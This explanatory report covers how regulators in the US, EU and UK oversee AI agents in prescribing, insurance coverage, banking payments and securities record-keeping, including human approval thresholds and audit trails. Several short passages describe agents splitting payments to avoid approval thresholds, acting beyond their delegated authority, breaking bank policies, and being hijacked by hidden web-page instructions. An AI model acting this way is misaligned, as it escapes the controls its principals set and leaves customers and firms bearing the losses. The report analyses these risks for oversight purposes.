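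In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that they had learned of it only after launch and that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answered the board's concern about current patients but did little about its concern over the later phases.

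Early results are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and no disagreement between doctor and AI rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

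The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review. Agreement between doctor and AI is also of little help in detecting mistakes they share. If a patient wrongly reports that her kidney test was normal, both will probably approve the renewal. In May, the state examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could reveal such an error.

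The phases are also too short to detect rare harm reliably. If doctors find no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If they still find none after 1,250 patients, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month in phase three and ten were dangerous, a random review of 5% would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

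It also provides little accountability. The state will not discipline a clinician whose only role was as the named prescriber on an AI renewal, so in phase three a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case. Injured patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

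Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. The company considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think the service now falls under the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, Doctronic's system, which may eventually prescribe alone, operates under a state contract, and there is no public sign that it has had the kind of federal review that UpDoc's narrower product went through.

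In July doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal, though the company expected to move to automated refills soon. By October Utah had four AI health pilots, and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that one authorisation goes beyond renewals to first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case.

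### AI in decisions about coverage

Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning approval before a patient receives a treatment. An AI system that handles these requests decides about payment, so it usually isn't a medical device. Its mistakes can still delay or prevent care.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers to cover about half its members through Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told these insurers in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but must consider each patient's circumstances. If software predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home, for example, the insurer cannot end her coverage on day 14 because of that prediction alone. A physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on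 medical necessity before the insurer issues it. CMS proposed more specific AI rules in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review selected services, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. A doctor's office can request approval in advance or have its claim reviewed before payment.

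Under WISeR, a licensed clinician must make any decision that a service fails Medicare's criteria. CMS does not require this for approvals, so software can approve a straightforward request on its own. However, CMS pays the reviewing companies a share of the money they save by preventing unnecessary care. If a company's share were 10%, refusing a $10,000 procedure would earn it $1,000. The clinician who signs the refusal works for that company, so her independence matters at least as much as the quality of the software.

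Some states have similar limits for the insurers they regulate. In California, only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Neither state can apply its insurance rules to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers with employer insurance. Federal law requires these plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals against a medical judgement, but not before they first refuse care.

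These coverage rules and the later phases of Utah's pilot all allow an AI to approve requests on its own, while a person handles refusals or difficult cases. This protects patients seeking coverage, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But a wrong approval is the dangerous mistake when an agent prescribes, so a rule that requires a person only for refusals would be a poor model for that use.

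### Medical devices under two EU laws

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into a risk class that requires an independent body to review it before sale. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until August 2028. Until then, the maker of a triage agent has to follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation but not those duties. After that, it has to follow both.

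The AI Act and device law both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. The AI Act already lets a manufacturer combine the paperwork and have one body assess both sets of requirements. It also adds duties that device law covers less directly, such as examining training data for bias, keeping automatic logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals that use the system have duties too.

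Manufacturers and the trade body MedTech Europe argue that applying the AI Act on top of device law adds cost and delay to products that regulators already review closely. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's product list. The Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission would have to take them into account when it writes detailed rules under device law.

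The argument for this change is strongest for conventional products, such as software that measures tumours on a scan, because a device assessor can test their accuracy thoroughly. It is weaker for agents. An assessor could find that a triage agent is accurate on average without checking whether a hospital can reconstruct why it sent one patient home, or stop it midway through a task. The AI Act's logging and oversight duties address those problems, but under the proposal, medical agents would face equivalent duties only once the Commission wrote them into device law. Combining the two assessments would remove much of the duplication while keeping the AI Act's duties in place.

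### One message, several rules

In the case of the woman with the blood pressure tablets, the American rules depend on which step the agent has reached and whether a person acts on its output.

| Step | Main rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her record | Federal privacy law (HIPAA) | Whether the agent understood what it read |
| Ranks her message for a nurse | Possibly excluded decision support | How carefully the nurse must check |
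| Tells her the dizziness can wait | Possibly device law | What evidence the FDA expects from an agent |
| Drafts the renewal for a doctor | Licensing law; the doctor is responsible | How many drafts she may approve in an hour |
| Sends the renewal alone | Licensing law, unless the state waives it; possibly device law | Who answers for a mistake |
| Books the visit | No specific health rule on the agent's choice | How soon the visit must be |
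| Insurer's software reviews the medicine | Medicare or state insurance rules | First refusals by self-funded employers |

HIPAA requires a clinic to control and record access to electronic health information, and a vendor that runs an agent for the clinic must accept privacy duties by contract. These rules do not limit what the agent concludes from that information.

The largest gap in oversight is between the agent's steps. Suppose the agent ranks the message as routine, drafts a 90-day renewal and books the first free appointment, which is in five weeks. A nurse sees only the ranking, and a doctor sees only the draft, which omits the dizziness because the agent has handled it separately. The patient keeps taking too high a dose and falls. The scheduling function is not a medical device, the ranking and the draft may both be decision support that is excluded from device regulation, and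 a licensed doctor signed the prescription.

If the FDA reviewed the triage function as a device, its policy for products with several functions would let it consider how the scheduling function affects triage. It could not do this if every function were outside device law. The clinic could still be liable for negligence, but a court would consider that only after the fall.

A patient who uses her own agent has less protection. If she downloads her record and gives it to a general-purpose assistant that does not work for her clinic or insurer, HIPAA no longer covers that copy. The assistant's company must follow consumer protection law, including a federal rule on reporting breaches of health data. If the assistant then asks the clinic to renew her prescription but leaves out her dizziness, the clinic's agent may handle the request correctly and still renew the wrong dose.

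## Delegated authority: what an agent may do and when a person must approve

People who delegate authority to an agent usually say what it may do but leave many of the limits unstated. For example, a patient who asks her assistant to renew a prescription has authorised the request, but she has probably not considered whether the assistant may leave out of it that she has been dizzy.

### Capability, access and authority

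An agent's authority is what it is permitted to do, its capability is what it is able to do, and its access is what its credentials and connections let it do. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a non-binding research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, treats the three separately and argues that risk depends on an agent's access and controls as well as its model.

The dangerous actions are the ones that an agent is capable of and has access to, but has no authority for. The building firm's payment agent, for example, is capable of composing any payment instruction. Its bank token gives it access to payments of up to £5,000 to known suppliers. The owner has authorised it to pay this week's invoices and keep £10,000 in the account. The bank will reject a payment of £6,000, but it will accept £4,000 to a known supplier for work nobody ordered, which the owner has not authorised.

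A firm can reduce the number of actions an agent is able but not authorised to take by narrowing its access until it nearly matches its authority. This works for limits that a computer can check, such as amounts, payees and dates, but not for "pay only if the bricks arrived undamaged", because the payment system has no information about the delivery. It also fails when the firm checks each action separately. Thirty payments of £900 would each pass a £5,000 limit but total £27,000. The DFSA paper therefore asks whether firms control the intended outcome as well as the permitted actions.

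The owner's instruction may also permit more than she meant. If she types "pay everything outstanding", the agent may pay an invoice she is disputing, even though she would not have approved that payment.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Courts have for centuries dealt with people who exceed their authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, describes agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents.

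A human agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to take the action. She has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that she is authorised because of something the principal said or did. For example, a building firm might privately forbid its site manager to spend more than £2,000. If he orders £8,000 of timber from a merchant who has filled his large orders for years, he has no actual authority. The firm still has to pay because the merchant relied on an appearance of authority that the firm created, but it can claim the loss from the manager.

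An AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense because the law does not recognise software as a person. It cannot legally consent, owe a duty of loyalty or pay damages. The Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

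Contracts that software makes can also bind its user. Nearly every US state has adopted a statute under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Deciding what happens when the software makes a mistake is harder. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that trades two programs had made at about 250 times the market price were binding, after examining what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test suits a program with fixed responses better than an AI agent, because an agent chooses its own steps and its developer may never have thought about the transaction in question.

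A firm is therefore usually bound by an AI agent's actions much as it would be by those of a site manager with apparent authority, and a private limit such as the £10,000 floor is no defence against a supplier who didn't know about it. But the firm can't sue the agent afterwards, as it could a manager. The supplier can't sue the agent either, whereas a human who falsely claims to have authority is normally liable to the person she misled. Firms have to replace these safeguards with technical limits, contracts with vendors and human approval, and regulators differ on which of these they ask for.

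### What the rules ask for

The OCC's framework for examiners covers limits and approval in two components. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the limits a bank may write down under permitted use include "who or what" may invoke the agent. The word "what" matters because another program may give the instruction.

The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. A person in the loop reviews and approves an action before the agent carries it out. A person on the loop monitors the agent and must have both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. An employee watching an agent make 400 transfers a minute has the authority but can't realistically intervene. The OCC suggests choosing between the two based on factors such as consequences, reversibility and volume, which fits its broader approach of ranking uses by risk.

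FINRA identifies the problem but does not specify a solution. Ruppert names no actions that need human approval, so a brokerage firm must decide which actions do in its own supervisory procedures.

The most specific proposals come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and whose decisions are not binding. It published final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the guidance's main recommendation on agents is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

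The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests, for example, requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people originally set for the agent. For payments above a certain value, it suggests approval by one or two people. A firm could also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment.

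The draft also advised firms to adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this from the final version and instead warned that agents "do not reason like humans", according to The Express Tribune. The change seems right, because an agent may need written limits that a manager can leave unstated for an employee. An employee already knows, for example, that the company wouldn't want her to empty its account and that she would lose her job if she did.

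The EU AI Act binds firms but contains much less detail on delegated authority. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires approval before an action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The duties begin to apply to credit agents in December 2027. Article 14 would then allow a bank to let an agent refuse loans automatically, as long as somebody could intervene.

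Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

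Colorado relies on human review after the decision. The deployer has 30 days to explain an adverse decision, so an applicant whom an agent refuses on 1 March may not learn enough to ask for a review until the end of the month.

| | Limits before the action | Human approval before the action | Review or intervention later | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | Permitted actions, data, systems and users | Suggested where the consequences justify it | Monitoring by someone able to intervene | None for banks |
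| FINRA | Left to the firm's procedures | Left to the firm's procedures | Annual testing and reporting | The general rules bind; the text on agents does not |
| FSB guidance | Prohibited actions and restricted connections (June draft) | At risk-based triggers | Checks on whether oversight works (June draft) | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No list of permitted actions | Only for remote biometric identification | Power to reverse an output or stop the system | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses such as credit |
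| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | None | Human review on request | Binding from January 2027 |

### When approval is worth the delay

Approval before an action prevents harm, while review afterwards can only correct it. If a lender wrongly refuses a loan, a reviewer can often still grant it, although the applicant may have lost the house in the meantime. If an agent sends money to a fraudster, the money may be gone by the time of the review. Colorado's approach therefore suits decisions about people much better than it would suit payments.

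A firm cannot have people approve everything, though. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that, according to the FSB's June draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps on each of 200 tasks a day, and an employee spends ten seconds checking each step, each day's work takes about 167 hours to check. In the draft, the FSB favoured having people set the boundaries and guardrails for agents, and it expected firms to sometimes need a second AI system to monitor the first.

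A risk-based trigger is a compromise between the two, and a firm can estimate where to set it. For example, one payment in 500 might be wrong, with reviewers catching 60% of the errors and each review costing £1 in staff time. If the firm can't recover a mistaken payment, reviewing a payment of L pounds saves an average of L × 1/500 × 0.6, or 0.0012 × L. This exceeds the £1 cost once the payment is larger than about £830. If the firm could usually get 90% of the money back, the threshold would rise to about £8,300. This is why the OCC lists reversibility among its factors.

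An agent can get around an approval threshold for single payments by splitting them. If a £2,400 payment needs approval, the agent might make three payments of £800 instead, without intending to deceive, because that finishes the task sooner. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the total per payee and per day. The payment system, not the agent, should enforce both limits, because an agent that misjudges a payment may also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

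### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The 60% in that calculation is an assumption, and experiments suggest the real figure could be much lower. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

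Professionals also follow AI suggestions that are wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

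An agent that rarely makes mistakes may make the reviewer's job harder, because people overlook things they seldom encounter. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An employee who approves an agent's payments may encounter an error in only one payment out of 500.

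None of these experiments involved payments, and a wrong payee may be easier to spot than an ambiguous shadow on a scan. Human review also doesn't always make matters worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but that combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI. The owner of the building firm is likely to know better than any agent whether the bricks arrived, so her approval is useful for confirming the delivery but adds very little as a check on the agent's arithmetic.

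A firm should ask people to approve only decisions where they have information or judgement that the software lacks, and ask rarely enough that they pay attention. The approver also needs to see the original invoice and instruction, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

Article 14 relies partly on making overseers aware of their tendency to trust automation. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues tested training about this bias in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). People who received it followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but were no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. Pairs did no better than individuals, which casts some doubt on the FSB's suggestion of dual authorisation and on the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches. However, two people who check separately may do better than two who work side by side.

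The FSB suggested in June that firms investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because someone who reviews a very accurate agent should approve nearly everything. A firm could learn more by planting mistakes. If it hides 50 false invoices among 5,000 real ones and an employee approves 20 of the false ones, her detection rate is 60%, and the firm can use that figure to set its threshold. None of the five texts in the table requires such a test.

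### When an agent passes its task to another firm's agent

When the building firm's agent passes the Spanish invoice to the payments company's agent, the owner's £10,000 floor is no longer enforced, even though neither agent breaks a rule it was given.

Under agency law, a human agent may appoint a subagent only if the principal has authorised it, and the agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software companies owe the owner no equivalent duty unless a contract creates one. If the owner's contract with the first company doesn't mention other firms' agents, she may find it hard to show that anyone promised to pass her limit on to those agents.

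The sector texts address part of the problem. If the payments company were a national bank, the OCC's framework would prompt an examiner to consider which outside programs may invoke its agent. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework's resilience component also covers external agents that arrive through a bank's channels. These measures protect the bank from outside agents, but they do not prompt it to ask what limits the sender was under. The FSB's June draft comes closer. It suggests that firms restrict an agent's contact with other agents until they are confident the contact is safe, test how agents interact, and give "sub-agents" only the permissions they need.

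Article 14 doesn't cover this payment because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. If a lender's agent instead passed part of a credit assessment to another company's agent, Article 14 would apply to the combined system, but the lender's employee might be able to stop only the lender's part. Colorado's rule has an advantage here because the right to human review depends on the outcome, so a refused applicant can ask the lender for a review however many firms' agents took part.

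Engineers have a partial solution in credentials that each holder can narrow before passing them on. *Macaroons* (Birgisson and colleagues at Google, 2014) describes one design. A bank, for example, issues a token with a cryptographic signature. The holder can add a restriction, such as "only this payee", by computing a new signature from the old signature and the restriction. The next holder receives only the new signature and can't recover the old one from it, so it can add restrictions but not remove any. The bank, which holds the original key, repeats the calculation and rejects the token if anyone has tampered with it.

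The payments company can't see the owner's balance, so her floor would first have to be converted into a spending limit. If the account holds £13,000, the first agent can spend £3,000 and could issue a token for that amount. At 87p to the euro, the €4,200 invoice comes to about £3,650, so the bank would refuse it. The first agent must also set that £3,000 aside, because two agents given the same allowance at once could together take the account down to £7,000. None of the rules in the table requires firms to use such credentials.

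### When a customer's own agent pays the wrong party

Suppose a customer gives her agent her online banking login and tells it to pay $900 to Hill Plumbing. The agent finds Hall Plumbing and pays that firm instead. Hall Plumbing ignores her emails, so she asks her bank to reimburse her.

In the United States, a consumer's rights over electronic transfers depend on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The rule usually caps the consumer's liability for such a transfer at $50 if they report a lost or stolen means of access within two business days of discovering the loss, and at $500 if they take longer. Liability can be higher if they fail to report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the statement showing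 them.

She probably can't use those caps. If the agent is legally her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, an exclusion applies because she gave that company the means of access. In the official commentary's example, a consumer gives a family member or co-worker access, and that person exceeds the authority given. The consumer is fully liable unless she has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. So US law does treat authority and access differently in this case, but the customer bears the loss when someone she gave access to exceeds their authority.

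*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes Regulation E as transferring liability to customers who share their passwords. Regulators wrote this exclusion with customers in mind who gave access to a relative they knew. It is less convincing for an agent that thousands of people use, since its developer is far better placed to prevent errors than any of its users.

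The customer may have a claim against the agent's company. Under a separate provision of Regulation E, a company that issues its own means of access to a consumer's account, without an agreement with the bank, takes on most of a bank's duties, including investigating and correcting errors such as incorrect transfers. This provision could cover an agent company that gives customers its own payment credential, but probably not one that only stores their bank passwords.

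A business would have even less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household purposes. Commercial transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, it can generally hold the business to the payment, even if nobody authorised it.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. She bears at most £35 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or failed to protect her credentials deliberately or through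 gross negligence.

The UK regulations do not expressly exclude payments made by someone the customer gave access to. A customer whose agent pays Hall Plumbing instead of Hill Plumbing can therefore argue that she consented only to paying Hill. The bank could reply that she let the agent consent for her, or that she deliberately broke the bank's terms by giving the agent her login. The regulations hold her only to terms that are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, so she has some grounds to contest a blanket ban on agents. English courts do not appear to have decided the question. If a court finds that she did consent and the agent entered the wrong account number, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

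British customers are also less likely to reach this point. For most online payments to a new payee, the bank must authenticate the customer with two factors and link the approval to the amount and the payee. If the agent has the customer's password but not her phone, the payment waits until she sees "Hall Plumbing" on the screen and confirms the payment. This requirement is close to the risk-based trigger the FSB recommends, and it already has legal force. The check fails if the agent also controls her phone, and banks can exempt small payments and trusted payees.

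Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer within the UK. The rules assume that the fraudster deceives the customer. If a false invoice deceives only the customer's AI agent, the bank could argue that the customer was not deceived.

| What happened | United States (Regulation E) | United Kingdom |
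|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the instruction and pays an honest stranger | The customer probably bears the loss | Depends on whether she consented and how she shared her login |
| She tells the bank to stop accepting the agent, and it lets another payment through | The bank bears the loss | The bank bears the loss |
| A fraudster's false invoice deceives the agent | Probably the customer's loss, because she gave the agent access | Possibly reimbursed, if deceiving the agent counts as deceiving her |
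| A criminal steals her login from the agent's company and uses it | Unauthorised, so the caps apply | Unauthorised, so she usually bears at most £35 |

A criminal could also take control of the agent with hidden instructions on a web page. In the United States, the customer would argue that the criminal initiated the transfer and that she never gave him access. The bank would argue that the transfer came from an agent she had given access. Regulation E's wording supports both arguments, and the statute puts the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised on the bank.

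### Banks' restrictions on outside agents

Large American banks have responded by blocking or limiting outside agents. Citi does not let them log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. It still lets certain open banking companies read account data if the customer agrees, so it treats access to information separately from authority to pay. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and believes that a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan has also said it would block agents. Beliūnas names Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley as other banks restricting them.

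US banks have found AI agents that they had not vetted inside customers' accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). Some agents tried to make transactions that broke the banks' policies, according to *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware). A ban is hard to enforce while an agent can log in with the customer's own password.

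Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that banks have told regulators agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. If an agent moved a customer's $20,000 from an account that pays nothing to one that pays 3%, she would gain $600 a year and her bank would lose cheap funding. An outright ban prevents these transfers as well as theft. A bank concerned only about safety could let agents propose transfers and ask the customer to approve each one, as Bank of America's position on human approval implies. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that block agents are also helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to gain access.

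In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' policies on customers' liability for losses involving agents, and whether lenders were acting unfairly. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act already bars banks from using contracts to take away consumers' rights. A term that makes a customer liable when her chosen agent pays the wrong plumber mostly repeats existing law, but one that makes her liable for every later fraud because she once used an agent would conflict with it, since she did not give the criminal access. The law is less clear when someone hijacks her agent, so a bank's wording could discourage customers from making claims they might win.

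### Which approach sets clearer limits

Sector regulators specify the limits of an agent's authority better than general AI laws do. The OCC and the FSB address individual actions, and a bank can turn their suggestions into settings for which tools the agent may use, how much it may pay, and which payments need a person's approval. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but gives no guidance on what the system should be allowed to do. Colorado's law sets no advance limits on an agent's actions.

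A bank can ignore the OCC's framework without breaking any rule, so a defender of general laws could fairly object that the framework's clear suggestions have less legal force than a vague duty. But a court that enforced Article 14 strictly still could not derive a payment limit from it. General laws do better on review, because they give a refused applicant a right that she can use herself, while the sector texts on agents do not.

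The UK's payment rules show that a sector regime can be both binding and specific, since they bind banks and tie approval to a particular amount and payee. For actions other than payments, British firms have broader duties, which the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) illustrates with examples of good and poor practice.

The advantage of sector rules is smallest for agents that customers choose themselves. The OCC and the FSB address their advice to financial institutions and their supervisors, who do not set the limits on these agents. The customer has to set them, usually in a sentence or two and without knowing how the agent might misread her instructions. In the United States, she also bears the loss if the agent misreads them.

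## Action lineage: reconstructing what an agent did

After an agent makes a serious mistake, someone has to establish what it did and on whose authority. Action lineage is the record that makes this possible.

Suppose a trader at a brokerage firm tells the firm's agent to buy $100,000 worth of shares in a drug company for a client if the latest research is favourable. The agent reads a favourable research note and asks a data vendor's agent for the share price. The shares trade at $40, but the company will split each share into ten on Monday. The vendor's agent adjusts the price too early and replies with $4. The broker's agent divides $100,000 by $4 and orders 25,000 shares at the market price, which costs $1 million.

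The order passes the firm's automatic check because it is under this client's $2 million limit. By the time an employee notices the mistake the next day, the price has dropped to $38, and the firm loses $45,000 on the 22,500 unwanted shares. To recover that money from the vendor, the firm has to show where the mistake began.

### How lineage differs from a log

An event log lists what happened in one system and when. The broker's log might show that the agent opened a research note, received a price and sent an order, without connecting these events to each other or to the trader's instruction. *Day 26｜Agent 做錯事後，Audit Log 應該記 Prompt 還是 Action？* (r00t4dog, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives a similar example. A customer service agent works on an order on behalf of an employee, Alice, and afterwards her team finds only the prompt and an entry showing a service account sent an email.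 Both records may be accurate, but the team can't tell which agent chose the recipient or whether Alice's permission covered sending email.

Data lineage, the history of a piece of data, could link the $4 to the vendor, but it could not show that the trader had set a limit of $100,000 or that no person approved the order.

An agent can also explain its own reasoning. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such an explanation is of very little use in a dispute, where the first question is who authorised the transaction and within what limits. The broker's agent might correctly explain that it bought 25,000 shares because they cost $4 each, but it could give an equally confident explanation if it had misread the instruction.

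### What a usable record contains

| Field | What the record would show for the mistaken order |
|---|---|
| Instruction | What the trader typed, who she is and when she typed it |
| Permission | Shares in one company, for one client, up to $100,000 |
| Agent and version | Which agent acted, on which model and with which settings |
| Data and tools | The research note as the agent read it, and the vendor's reply of $4 |
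| Intermediate steps | Each tool call in order, and the calculation of 25,000 shares |
| Approval | The order passed the $2 million check, and no person approved it |
| Result | 25,000 shares bought at $40 each |

Every entry for a task needs the same task identifier, or an investigator has to guess which price request belongs to which order. r00t4dog also recommends attaching each approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the action's exact contents. If a supervisor approves an order for 2,500 shares and the agent then changes it to 25,000, the codes no longer match.

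The best place to capture most of this is the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, points out that everything the model reads and every tool call passes through the harness first. Darinor recommends keeping, in a place the agent cannot rewrite, a copy of what the model read.

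A usable record doesn't have to contain every word the model generated. r00t4dog advises against requiring the model's private reasoning in the record, and suggests masking or summarising sensitive prompts so that firms don't keep personal data forever for the sake of completeness.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The logs must help companies identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise it in use.

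Article 12 specifies the contents of the logs only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. The provider of a credit agent has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 probably covers intermediate steps such as rerunning a credit score with different income figures, because a lender could hardly notice the reruns unless the agent logged each one. But a provider could log only the application and the final recommendation, and argue that this is enough for the system's purpose.

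*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from delegation, unclear roles and poor oversight. For example, a log could record that a loan officer approved a recommendation, but not that she thought a colleague had already checked the applicant's income. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published practical, non-binding advice on record-keeping under the Act to help companies until the European standards are ready.

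Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires, which can mean keeping them for several years. An online shop has no such rule, so if its credit agent refuses a customer in January and she complains in September, the shop may already have deleted the log.

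According to Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use it to obtain a supplier's logs, although the provision does not mention logs. The provision also exempts free open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

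### What American securities rules require

SEC Rule 17a-3 determines which records a brokerage firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 determines how long it must keep them. For each customer order, the firm must record the account, the terms, the relevant times, the execution price and the people responsible, and keep that record for three years. It must keep its main ledgers for six years. FINRA Rule 4511 sets a six-year default for records that FINRA's rules require without specifying a period.

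The firm must also keep the communications it sends and receives about its business, including internal memos, for three years. The trader's typed instruction would qualify. The price request and the vendor's reply probably would too, because the rule isn't limited to messages that people write. However, the SEC does not appear to have settled whether the rule covers messages between agents. The agent's division of $100,000 by $4 is harder to describe as a communication.

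Since December 2021, the SEC has enforced this rule by imposing more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that failed to keep business messages their staff sent through personal texts and apps such as WhatsApp.

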